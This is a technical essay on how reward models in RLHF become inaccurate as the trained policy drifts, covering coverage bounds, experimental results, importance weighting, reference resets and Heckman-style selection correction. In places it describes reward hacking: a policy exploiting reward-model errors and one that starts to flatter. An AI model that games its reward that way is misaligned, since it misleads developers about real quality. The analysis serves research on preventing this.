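Several theoretical results limit how wrong a reward model can be on a new policy's responses, given how wrong it is on the old ones. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a bound of this kind. Let $e$ be the reward model's error on a response and $w$ the new policy's probability of writing that response divided by the old policy's. The average error under the new policy equals the average of $w \cdot e$ under the old one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this can't exceed the root-mean-square of $w$ times the root-mean-square of $e$:

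$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[r]\,\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{1+\chi^2}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[(\hat r - r)^2\big]}$$

The $\chi^2$ divergence also measures how far apart two distributions are, and it equals the old-policy average of $w^2$ minus 1. The square root that contains it is the coverage coefficient, which multiplies the reward model's error on its training distribution. The coefficient can also account for a change in prompts, and Tang and colleagues show how to split it into one factor for the prompts and one for the policy.

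The bound assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the old policy could have written anything the new one writes, and that the $\chi^2$ divergence is finite. It also takes the training error as given, but Tang and colleagues point out that developers typically can't observe this error because preference labels don't contain the true reward.

The bound is rarely informative at the KL divergences that RLHF reaches. With rewards between 0 and 1, the average error cannot exceed 1, so a bound above 1 adds nothing. The coverage coefficient is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is 2.7 at 2 nats and 148 at 10 nats. At 10 nats, the bound is therefore useful only if the reward model's typical error on old responses is below 0.7% of the reward scale. Ackermann and colleagues plot training runs on an axis that extends to 80 nats, where the coefficient is at least $10^{17}$.

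The one-feature example doesn't keep rewards between 0 and 1, but the inequality still holds. The line's root-mean-square error on the old responses is 0.35. When the policy reaches 2, the bound on the average error is 2.6 and the actual error is 1. When the policy reaches 4, the bound is about 1,050 and the actual error is 4.

The bound is loose in these cases because it has to cover the worst one, where all the error is on the responses that the new policy favours. That case can occur. Low training error does not guarantee low regret, as the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) puts it. Regret is the true reward lost by using the trained policy instead of the best possible one.

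Suppose a reward model is right about everything except one type of worthless response, to which it gives the maximum score of 1. The old policy writes this type once in a million responses, so the model's root-mean-square error is only 0.001. A new policy that wrote only this type would get a perfect score but no true reward. Its coverage coefficient is 1,000, so the bound is 1,000 times 0.001, or 1, which equals the actual error. Tightening the bound therefore requires a further assumption about where the errors lie. The example doesn't show how often real reward models make this kind of mistake, or whether training would ever lead to such a policy.

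Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that training often doesn't exploit a reward model's errors on responses the policy rarely writes. The usual training algorithms are policy gradient methods, in which each response affects the update in proportion to its current probability, so a very rare response has almost no influence, however high its score. Shang and colleagues prove that if the reward model is wrong only about a sufficiently rare set of responses, training on its scores and training on the true reward produce nearly the same policy for a while.

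The longer training lasts, the rarer the set must be. The allowed probability shrinks as $e^{-10B^2T}$, where $T$ is the training time (roughly the learning rate times the number of steps) and $B$ is the size of the largest feature vector in the model of the policy. If $B = 1$, errors are at most 1, and the two policies must differ by no more than 1%, the wrong responses must have a combined starting probability below about one in a million for $T = 1$, and below one in 24 billion for $T = 2$. The proof also covers only a simple kind of policy with one prompt, exact gradients and no KL penalty.

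This fits with the calculation for the KL-penalised objective, in which a type of response that made up one in 10,000 outputs came to dominate the new policy. That calculation is for the end point of training, and Shang and colleagues show that training may take a very long time to get there, which benefits developers who stop early.

Their result offers less protection against misspecification, because it requires the reward model to be right about all the common responses. The straight line is slightly wrong almost everywhere. It pushes the policy from 0 to 1, then to 2 and on to 4, and at each stage it misjudges responses that the policy has begun to write often. A reward model with a small, consistent slope in the wrong direction is probably more dangerous than one with a single large error far from the policy's usual responses.

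### Measured accuracy on unfamiliar responses

This problem appeared before anyone used RLHF on chat assistants. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reports an experiment with Atari games, where the game score is the true reward. The researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The predicted reward kept rising while the agent's game score collapsed.

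For language models, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured reward models' accuracy directly. Their policy was a fine-tuned version of Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and a stronger public reward model supplied the gold labels. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of response pairs from the policy itself and from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by other language models.

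The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback ranked 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly but only 58.7% of the policy's pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Some of that drop occurred because the policy's pairs are harder to rank, since even the reward model trained only on them ranked 66.0% correctly. The mismatch in training data accounts for about 7 of the 17.5 points. When a quarter of the training prompts had pairs from the policy, accuracy on the policy's pairs rose to 61.6%, and accuracy on UltraFeedback fell by less than a point.

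Razin and colleagues then trained policies against these reward models. The models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but inaccurate on the policy's responses trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Low accuracy may not be the only reason. The model trained only on UltraFeedback also gave the policy's responses more similar scores, with half the variance of the model trained on the policy's own pairs, and small score differences slow learning. The team confirmed this with an artificial reward model that ranked every pair correctly but compressed the score differences. Training against it raised the true reward more slowly than training against several less accurate models.

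These accuracy figures are for the policy before any reinforcement learning, so they measure the initial mismatch but not its growth. Malik and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about what happens later. RewardBench 2 tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, and on most of them the model must pick the one good response out of four. Malik and colleagues compared reward models' results on this test with how useful the models were in two applications, both starting from the same 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT.

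In best-of-16 sampling, this policy writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one. The policy stays fixed, whereas PPO changes it throughout training. The table leaves out three deliberately poor reward models. The two applications use different sets of tasks, so scores can be compared within a column but not across columns.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
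|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, with matching training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built on a Tulu model, with other training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward models built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among the starting policy's responses. Yet PPO worked worst with them, raising the policy only slightly above its starting score of 54.1. Lowering the KL penalty did not close the gap. This would be expected if the reward models were accurate near the starting policy and unreliable further from it, although Malik and colleagues didn't measure their accuracy as the policy changed.

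The table also complicates the case for selection bias. Two of the Llama-based models were trained on the same comparisons and with the same settings as a Tulu-based model, but they reached 54.5 and 55.8 after PPO, while the Tulu-based model reached 60.4. All three had to extrapolate in the same places because they had the same labels missing, so the difference must come from how each network extrapolates or from some other effect of the network it was built on. Malik and colleagues found one such effect, which is that reward models give slightly higher scores to responses from the language model they were built on.

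Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested a broader kind of shift in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from much smaller ones, using one preference dataset at a time, and tested them on other datasets about the same general quality, such as helpfulness. A reward model that beat its small teacher on its training dataset often lost much of its lead on the others. One trained on a harmlessness dataset beat its teacher by 1.48 percentage points on that dataset but by only 0.52 points on another. Even with a training method designed to transfer well, one model beat its teacher by 0.33 points on its own dataset but trailed it by 2.61 points on another.

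Those numbers are less relevant to a drifting policy than they may seem, because moving to another dataset changes the prompts, the style of the responses and the annotators all at once. If the new annotators have different standards, they may label the same response differently, and a reward model could then be less accurate even if it had correctly learned the preferences it was trained on.

### Why held-out accuracy hides the problem

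Developers normally check a reward model on comparisons held back from training. If the old policy produced the responses in both sets, the test measures only average accuracy on that policy's responses. In the one-feature example, the straight line ranks 99.8% of held-out pairs correctly, so a developer would need more than 400 pairs to expect a single mistake. The test would not reveal that the same line will rank 99.8% of pairs wrongly once the policy reaches 4. Holding out different prompts or labellers doesn't help, because the responses still come from the same policy. Lenders have the same difficulty when they test a credit score only on the applicants they accepted.

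Public benchmarks partly avoid this by using responses from many language models, but none of those is the policy in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues found much the same on several benchmarks when they included reward models that didn't match the policy. They recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own policy instead of downloading the finished model.

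Accuracy also counts every wrongly ranked pair equally. Shang and colleagues argue that ranking two poor responses in the wrong order does little damage, since training moves away from both, but overrating a response that the policy already writes fairly often does a lot of damage. They devised versions of accuracy that weight mistakes by their expected harm to training. These usually predicted the results of RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes weak. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends checking the trained policy with tests that don't involve the reward model, and looking closely at responses with unusually high scores and little independent support.

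## Can importance weighting correct the bias?

A developer can refit a reward model to suit a new policy without new labels by giving more weight to any old labelled pairs that resemble the new policy's outputs and less weight to the rest. This is called importance weighting. Lenders do something similar when they build a credit score and give more weight to accepted applicants who resemble rejected ones. Shimodaira's result for misspecified models gives the right weights, at least when data are unlimited.

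### The weight for a labelled pair

The importance weight of a case is its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the training distribution. A labelled comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a choice, so Ackermann and colleagues write the weight as

$$w = \frac{P(x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_l \mid x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)}{P(x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l \mid x)\,P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w \mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

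The probabilities of the prompt and the labeller's choice cancel out of the weight, because both policies answer the same prompts and a labeller would choose the same way whichever policy had written the two responses. If the new policy is three times as likely as the old one to write the winning response and half as likely to write the losing one, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

The second cancellation depends on the labels being missing at random. With thumbs ratings, the formula would also need a factor for how likely pleased and displeased users are to click, which can't be calculated from either policy's probabilities.

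In most applications nobody knows the ratios. At Meta, for example, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026, *Beyond IPS*) had to estimate them for advertising policies by training a classifier to predict which policy had chosen an ad. Language models are a rare exception, because the developer can compute the probability of any response exactly by running it through both models and adding up the log probabilities of its tokens under each model. This took Ackermann and colleagues about ten minutes on eight GPUs for a dataset of nearly 280,000 pairs.

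The developer has to know which policy wrote each response and with what sampling settings. The comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected include summaries written by Reddit users, which have no sampling probability. When the old policy is unknown, Xu, Ye and colleagues estimate it in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) by fine-tuning a model on the responses, so the weights are no longer exact.

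### Weighting the straight line

In the one-feature example, the true reward peaks at $x = 2$, and the best straight line for the old responses has a slope of 1. Once the policy's mean has moved to $m$, each old response gets a weight of $e^{mx - m^2/2}$. The weighted responses have the distribution of responses centred on $m$, for which the best line has a slope of $1 - m/2$. At $m = 2$ the slope is 0, which is correct because the policy's mean is already at the peak and neither more nor less detail would improve the responses on average.

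Now suppose training happens in rounds. In each round, the developer refits the line, then trains the policy with $\beta = 1$ and a KL penalty measured from the policy at the start of that round. Training on a line with slope $s$ moves the policy's mean by $s/\beta$. With unlimited labels, the rounds go as follows.

| Round | Mean, no weights | True reward, no weights | Mean, full weights | True reward, full weights |
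|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.75 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.25 | 1.88 | 0.75 |

The weighted line flattens as the policy approaches the peak, so the policy settles there. The unweighted line keeps its slope of 1, so the policy moves past the peak. After two rounds, though, the unweighted policy is ahead because its longer steps happen to land on the peak. An experiment with only a few rounds could therefore wrongly rank the unweighted method above the weighted one.

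### How many labels are left

Weighting has a cost that unlimited labels hide. When a few cases carry most of the weight, the fit depends on those few. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative as the weighted sample:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size $n_{\text{eff}}$ equals $n$ when all weights are equal and falls to 1 when one case has all the weight. In a large sample, $n_{\text{eff}}/n$ approaches $1/(1+\chi^2)$, which is one over the square of the coverage coefficient. A large coverage coefficient therefore weakens the guarantees for an unweighted reward model and also limits how well weighting can correct the model's bias.

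In the one-feature example, the weights follow a log-normal distribution, and the share is $e^{-2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ for single responses. A pair's weight is the product of two independent ratios, so the share for pairs is $e^{-4\,\mathrm{KL}}$. At a KL of 0.5 nats, 10,000 labelled pairs count as about 1,350. At 1 nat they count as about 180, and at 2 nats, where the policy has reached the peak, as about 3. At that point, half of the total weight is on the roughly 23 pairs whose two values of $x$ add up to more than 4.

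Weights in real training runs needn't be log-normal, but for any two policies the share can't exceed $e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$ for single responses or $e^{-2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ for pairs. At 10 nats, that is at most about two pairs in a billion. Small differences per token multiply into large weights over the length of a response. If the new policy makes each token of a 50-token answer 10% more likely, the answer's ratio is 117, and a pair of such answers has a weight of nearly 14,000.

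A common compromise raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0 gives the ordinary fit, a power of 1 gives the full correction, and anything between gives some of the correction with less of the noise. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, derive a large-sample formula for the noise at each power in linear regression. The next table applies it to the straight line when the policy's mean is 2, for single responses whose reward labels have noise with a standard deviation of 1. The entries are typical errors in the slope, which should be 0. (The formula is only rough for 100 labels.)

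| Labels | No weights | Power 0.5 | Power 0.85 | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.63 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The best power for the weights depends on how many labels there are, how far the policy has moved and how wrong the model's functional form is, and a developer knows only the first two. Zhang and colleagues therefore average fits made with several powers and use the data to choose how much each fit counts. If the model's functional form is right, their method converges to the unweighted fit, because weighting would then add noise without correcting any bias.

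### Off-policy corrected reward modeling

Ackermann and colleagues added importance weighting to RLHF in a method they call off-policy corrected reward modeling. In principle the reward model should change after every policy update, but refitting it that often would take far too much compute, so they work in stages. The first stage is ordinary RLHF, in which PPO trains the policy on 100,000 sampled responses. They then weight every labelled pair using the probabilities that the current and starting policies assign to its responses, refit the reward model on the weighted pairs, and train the policy on another 100,000 responses. Every stage uses the same labelled pairs.

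In each new stage, they also measure the KL penalty from the policy at the start of that stage, reasoning that the refitted reward model is most accurate there. They reset PPO's optimizer and its value network, a second model that predicts how much reward to expect, because both have adapted to the old scores.

They prove a bound for the refitted reward model. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected loss on the current policy's comparisons exceeds the lowest loss that any parameters could achieve by at most

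$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of labelled pairs, $W$ is the largest possible weight and $C$ is the largest possible loss on one pair. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well reward models of this type could fit pure noise in $N$ comparisons, and it typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. The excess therefore disappears as the number of labels grows, which isn't true of the unweighted fit when the reward model is misspecified. But $W$ multiplies everything, so offsetting it takes $W^2$ times as many labels. In the one-feature example, a pair at the centre of the policy with mean 2 has a weight of 55. If that were the largest weight, offsetting it would take about 3,000 times as many labels. Ackermann and colleagues point out that a consistent reward model doesn't guarantee that the whole training process reaches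 the best policy.

In the two-dimensional example, which used the full weights, the method came close to the best policy in three stages, while ordinary PPO stalled. The language-model experiments used summaries of Reddit posts and a chatbot dataset with the long examples removed. A public reward model with 8 billion parameters served as the gold model and labelled 278,496 pairs from each starting policy. The table gives the percentage of responses that the gold model scored higher than the dataset's reference answers. It includes direct preference optimization (DPO) and a weighted version of it (WPO), which train the policy directly on the labelled pairs without a reward model.

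| Task and policy | Starting policy | DPO | WPO | PPO | Corrected, two stages | Corrected, three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 43.7 | 47.0 | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6 | 76.1 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1 | 64.8 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5 | 70.3 | 71.5 | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |
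| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5 | 12.4 | 10.9 | 21.3 | 25.3 | 24.5 |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3 | 67.6 | 64.5 | 66.1 | 68.5 | 69.5 |

The 6.9B runs used GRPO, a relative of PPO, instead of PPO. The first row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of two to three points for the last three columns. Every other row is a single run. The corrected method beats PPO in all six settings, by a lot on summaries and by a few points on chat. On summaries, PPO trained on 300,000 responses, as many as the three-stage method and more than the two-stage one, so longer training doesn't explain the difference. The result also held with a different judge. When GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the pairs and compared the final summaries, PPO won 57.0% of the time and the three-stage method 70.4%.

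### What produced the gain

The weights in these language-model experiments were nearly equal. Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 to limit the noise. A log ratio of 10, which means the current policy writes the pair 22,000 times as often, becomes a factor of 1.01. They also computed each ratio against a mixture of 90% old policy and 10% current policy, which caps it at 10 before the power applies, so no weight could exceed 1.0023. A pair had to become about $10^{46}$ times less likely to lose a tenth of its weight. Ratios over two long responses can get that small, so the weights weren't identical, but they were far from the ones in the theorem. In the one-feature example, a power of 0.001 changes the slope at a mean of 2 from 1 to 0.999, and the policy would still go over the peak, as it does without weights.

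Ackermann and colleagues defend the setting as roughly a geometric mean of the ratios for individual tokens. The chat responses had 106 tokens each, so a geometric mean over a pair of responses would correspond to a power of about 0.005, somewhat stronger than theirs. In two-stage runs where PPO scored 64.4%, they also tried powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, which scored 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%. If weighting were responsible for the gain, a thirtyfold increase in the power should have visibly changed the score, but these differences are about what one would expect from changing the random seed.

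An ablation that adds the parts of a method one at a time points to a different cause. All of these runs used Pythia 1B, a summarization task and a single seed.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, resetting the value network and optimizer | 60.0% |
| PPO, measuring KL from a more recent policy | 67.5% |
| Corrected method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Corrected method, three stages | 71.7% |

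Changing the reference for the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model gave 7.9 of the 9 points that the two-stage method gained. How much refitting the reward model added depends on training length, which Ackermann and colleagues don't state for the ablations. If the run with the new KL reference lasted 200,000 responses, it should be compared with the two-stage method, and refitting added 1.1 points, well within the variation between seeds. If it lasted 300,000, refitting added 4.2 points.

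Even those points might not come from the weights. None of the runs refitted the reward model with equal weights, and refitting could help by itself. A newly trained reward model makes somewhat different random errors, so responses that benefited from the old model's errors would lose that advantage. Separating the two effects would take one more run, with the same stages and KL references but all weights set to 1. It would also help to know how accurately each refitted reward model ranks the current policy's responses, but Ackermann and colleagues plot this only for the two-dimensional example. For the language models, they report only gold scores and win rates.

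The method still beat PPO in experiments with fewer labelled pairs. But the weights were nearly equal, so they barely reduced the effective sample size. These experiments therefore don't show that the method could tolerate the larger reduction that highly unequal weights would cause.

### Resetting the reference

ProRL, a 2025 method for long reinforcement learning runs, uses reference resets, which means it measures the KL penalty from a recent policy. Ackermann and colleagues describe this as identical to the third row of their ablation. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, explain why such resets can help even when the reward is exactly right.

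They construct a case in which the starting policy produces the best response to a prompt at least one time in six. Training by exact gradient ascent can still make that response exponentially rare, even while the average reward keeps rising, because probability moves to other responses that are merely better than average. The best response then has almost no influence on the updates, and recovering it takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty measured from the starting policy doesn't prevent this at any strength. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the best reward, and a weak penalty counteracts the shift only after the best response has become rare.

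With resets, each stage can use a strong penalty, which keeps the policy close to where it began the stage and makes the small improvement easy to find. The improvements add up. If every stage reached its exact optimum, the policy after $t$ stages would give each response a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,t\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the constructed case, the number of steps grows roughly with the cube of the required precision, not exponentially. Huang and colleagues prove their full guarantees only for a simplified policy built on fixed features, and they treat each response as a single unit rather than a sequence of tokens.

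The formula is the optimum for a single stage with coefficient $\beta/t$, so resets lead to the same optimum as a weaker penalty, but more safely. When Ackermann and colleagues tried weaker penalties with ordinary PPO, the gold score improved but didn't reach the level of their method, which fits the theory that the path to the optimum matters.

It also changes what their results imply about selection bias. The policy in the third row of the ablation was optimized harder against the original, uncorrected reward model and scored much better under the gold model. If that reward model had already been misleading, optimizing harder should have lowered the gold score. It seems more likely that ordinary PPO stopped before achieving all the improvement the reward model could still provide. In the table of rounds, this corresponds to the unweighted policy moving from 1 to 2, where resets appear to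 solve the problem. The next two rounds show what would happen if the reward model stayed the same. Ackermann and colleagues ran their own method for up to five stages, where the win rate levelled off at 74.9%, but they report no similarly long run with resets alone.

### A comparison with and without weights

Malmir and colleagues tested importance weighting in advertising, with a controlled comparison that the RLHF experiments lack. They trained a reward model on ads chosen by one policy to predict whether a user will click an ad. They then used the model to estimate how well other candidate policies would do at choosing ads, and picked the best. One version of the model weighted all the training data equally, and another gave more weight to ads the candidate policies would show. They kept everything else the same.

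In a simulator, where the true value of each policy could be computed, the weights helped most when the policies differed most. In runs with an effective share below 0.4, weighting cut the average error in a policy's estimated value from 7.2% to 2.65%, and the best policy was picked in 81% of runs, up from 67%. Where the effective share was 0.7 or more, weighting raised the error slightly, from 1.59% to 1.86%. Capping the weights at 1, which removes all the extra emphasis on unfamiliar ads, undid most of the benefit at low overlap. Caps of 10, 20 and 100 worked about equally well.

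On real traffic with five candidate policies, importance weighting reduced the error from 14.1% to 11.56% and raised the rate of picking the best policy from 36% to 40%. The leading candidates were so close that their order flipped in 24 of 50 subsamples, so the improvement in picking the best policy means little.

This is better evidence for importance weighting than anything in the RLHF experiments, but it comes from much milder shifts. The simulated policies had effective shares between 0.25 and 0.85. With log-normal weights, the effective share of labelled pairs would drop below 0.25 once the policy had moved 0.35 nats, which is very early in a typical RLHF run. The advertising policies were also fixed in advance and had not been trained to exploit the reward model's errors.

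### Weighting by the wrong probability

DPO also trains on old pairs while the policy changes, so it has a version of the same mismatch. It replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss with $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Weighted Preference Optimization (2024) multiplies the loss on each pair by the current policy's probabilities of the two responses, so pairs the policy is more likely to generate count for more.

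Ackermann and colleagues object that WPO's weights leave out the denominator, which is the old policy's probability of writing the responses. Suppose the current policy is equally likely to write pair A and pair B, but the old policy was 100 times as likely to write A. The dataset then contains about 100 copies of A for every B. The correct ratio gives B 100 times the weight of A, so the two have equal influence. WPO weights them equally, so A still has 100 times the influence of B. Its weights would be right only if the old policy had written every response equally often.

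They call WPO a reasonable heuristic. It did better than DPO in three of their six settings and worse in the other three, which doesn't quite support their claim that it improved consistently on DPO. They also normalised the weights for length, so we can learn little from their results about the effect of the missing denominator.

### Correcting the estimate instead of the model

Weights can also correct what a reward model predicts about a policy, without changing the reward model. Xu and colleagues estimate how often the new policy's responses would beat the old policy's. They begin with a preference model's prediction $\hat g$ and then add a correction from the labelled pairs, where $c$ is 1 if the labeller chose $y_1$ and 0 otherwise:

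$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_0 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_0 \mid x)}\right)\big(c - \hat g(x, y_1, y_0)\big)$$

The last bracket is the preference model's error on a pair a person has judged, and the ratios weight errors more heavily on responses that the new policy favours. Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust. If the preference model is right, its errors average to zero and the ratios don't matter. If the ratios are right, the correction removes the preference model's bias, however bad the model is. When both are slightly wrong, the remaining bias is proportional to the product of the two errors.

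Xu and colleagues checked this with generated film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the labeller so that they knew the true value, 68.1%. They corrupted the preference model by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and the importance ratios by using the wrong model for the old policy. Across 500 simulations, the error shrank as labels accumulated when at least one of the two was intact. When both were corrupted, the error hardly shrank after 800 labels.

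This correction suits RLHF in that developers can often compute the ratios exactly. The formula also does not multiply the two ratios together, so the effective share falls as $e^{-2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, and 10,000 pairs at 2 nats have an effective sample size of about 180 rather than 3. But the correction still becomes too noisy to use when the policy moves far enough from the training data. In the one-feature example, the straight line overrates the policy by 1 point at a mean of 2, and a correction of this kind from 10,000 noisy reward labels has a standard error of 0.34, which is small enough to be useful. At a mean of 4, the line overrates the policy by 4 points, and the standard error is about 490.

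Xu and colleagues assume in their theory that the ratios stay below some constant, and in practice they clip large ones. Clipping limits the noise by shrinking the correction for the responses that need it most. Policies they trained with the method on a public dialogue dataset beat PPO policies in 57% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o, with both methods using the same reward model. That is a modest gain, and the experiment doesn't show how much of it came from correcting for changes in the policy.

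Malmir and colleagues gained more from such a correction. On real traffic, adding it to the unweighted reward model cut the error in estimated values from 14.1% to 1.9%, far more than refitting with weights did. Adding it to the weighted model gave an error of 2.04%. Developers might therefore benefit more from using weights to check a policy that hasn't changed much than from using them to retrain its reward model.

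A related method uses a similar formula to reduce noise rather than correct bias. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train a larger auxiliary model of people's preferences and use it to label fresh responses from the old policy, which are easy to generate. These labels cancel some of the random noise in the reward model's loss. Ye and colleagues prove that this makes a misspecified reward model's parameters less variable. However, the method still estimates the best fit for the old policy's responses. In the straight-line example, it would estimate the slope of 1 more precisely.

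### Ignoring changes that don't matter

Much of the variation in the weights may have nothing to do with quality. A new policy might start more sentences with "However" or prefer one synonym to another, and each habit changes the probability of whole responses even if labellers don't care about it. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* that such irrelevant changes add noise to a weighted fit even when the ratios are known exactly.

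The choice of features used to compute the weights can greatly change the effective sample size. Suppose the level of detail shifts by one standard deviation, which contributes 0.5 nats of KL divergence, and 100 independent habits of wording each shift by a fifth of a standard deviation, which together add 2 nats. Weighting 10,000 pairs on all of these features would give an effective sample size of less than one, compared with about 1,350 if the weights used only the level of detail.

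Jiao and colleagues try to get this benefit in three steps. They train a network to compress each input into a few features that preserve what predicts the label, estimate the ratio between the two distributions of those features, and fit a weighted classifier. Their error bounds depend on the number of compressed features, not the number of original ones. Across six classification datasets, the method had the highest average accuracy of the four variants they compared. They didn't test reward models.

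A developer who used this approach for a reward model would lose the exact ratios. The policies provide probabilities for whole responses, not for compressed versions of them, so the developer would have to estimate the ratios with a classifier, as advertisers do. A bigger difficulty is that the network learns which features to keep from the old labels. If the old policy almost never flattered anyone, flattery would predict few of those labels, and the network might discard it. The weights would then not reflect the change if a new policy began to flatter.

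## Does Heckman's correction carry over?

Importance weights correct selection bias only if labels are missing at random. When users choose which responses to rate, hidden factors can leave a bias that even exact weights don't remove. The economist James Heckman devised a correction for this problem in the 1970s. It models the decision to give a label alongside the label itself and estimates how closely the two are linked.

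### An outcome equation and a selection equation

Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, a working paper that *Econometrica* published in 1979, took women's wages as an example. A survey records wages only for women who have jobs, and these women may differ from the others in ways the survey doesn't capture. The model has one equation for the outcome and one for selection:

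$$y = x\beta + \varepsilon, \qquad d = z\gamma + u, \qquad y \text{ is observed only if } d > 0$$

Here $y$ is the wage, $x$ holds the features that affect it, $d$ is a hidden inclination to work and $z$ holds the features that affect that inclination. The outcome error $\varepsilon$ and the selection error $u$ stand for everything the features leave out. Both are normal with mean zero. Their standard deviations are $\tau$ and 1, and their correlation is $\rho$.

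If $\rho$ is positive, women who are unusually inclined to work also tend to earn more than their features predict. The average wage among women who work is then

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, z, d>0] = x\beta + \rho\tau\,\lambda(z\gamma), \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)}$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution, so that $\Phi(z\gamma)$ is the chance of having a label. The function $\lambda$, called the inverse Mills ratio, grows as labels get rarer. With a correlation of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the labelled cases average 0.70 too high when 20% of cases have labels, and 0.175 too high when 80% do.

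Heckman's insight was that selection bias amounts to leaving a relevant variable out of a regression. That variable is $\lambda$, and an analyst can estimate it in two steps:

1. Fit a probit model, which predicts from $z$ whether a case has a label, to all cases with and without labels.
2. Compute $\lambda$ for each labelled case and add it as an extra feature in a least-squares regression of $y$ on $x$.

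The coefficient on $\lambda$ estimates $\rho\tau$, and predictions for the whole population use $x\beta$ alone. The first step needs the features of the unlabelled cases, which developers have if they keep logs of unrated responses.

Leaving $\lambda$ out can make a feature look important when it isn't. Having children affects whether a woman works, so among working women it can seem to affect wages even if it doesn't. The same could happen with length in user ratings. If users rate long answers less often, and are more likely to rate when pleased, the few ratings of long answers will come from especially pleased users, and a reward model will learn to score long answers higher. If every response had the same chance of being rated, only the intercept would be wrong, which wouldn't harm a reward model.

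The bias can also affect one outcome but not another in the same sample. In survey data on women aged 30 to 44, Heckman found evidence of it in hours worked but little in hourly wages.

### Yes-or-no ratings

A thumbs rating has only two values, so least squares doesn't suit it. The usual replacement is the bivariate probit, which keeps both equations but supposes that the analyst sees only the sign of $y$. If $c = 1$ means thumbs-up and $S = 1$ means that the user left a rating, then

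$$P(c=1,\,S=1 \mid x, z) = \Phi_2(x\beta,\; z\gamma;\; \rho)$$

where $\Phi_2$ is the cumulative distribution of two standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$. The analyst chooses $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\rho$ together to make the observed thumbs-up, thumbs-down and missing ratings as probable as possible.

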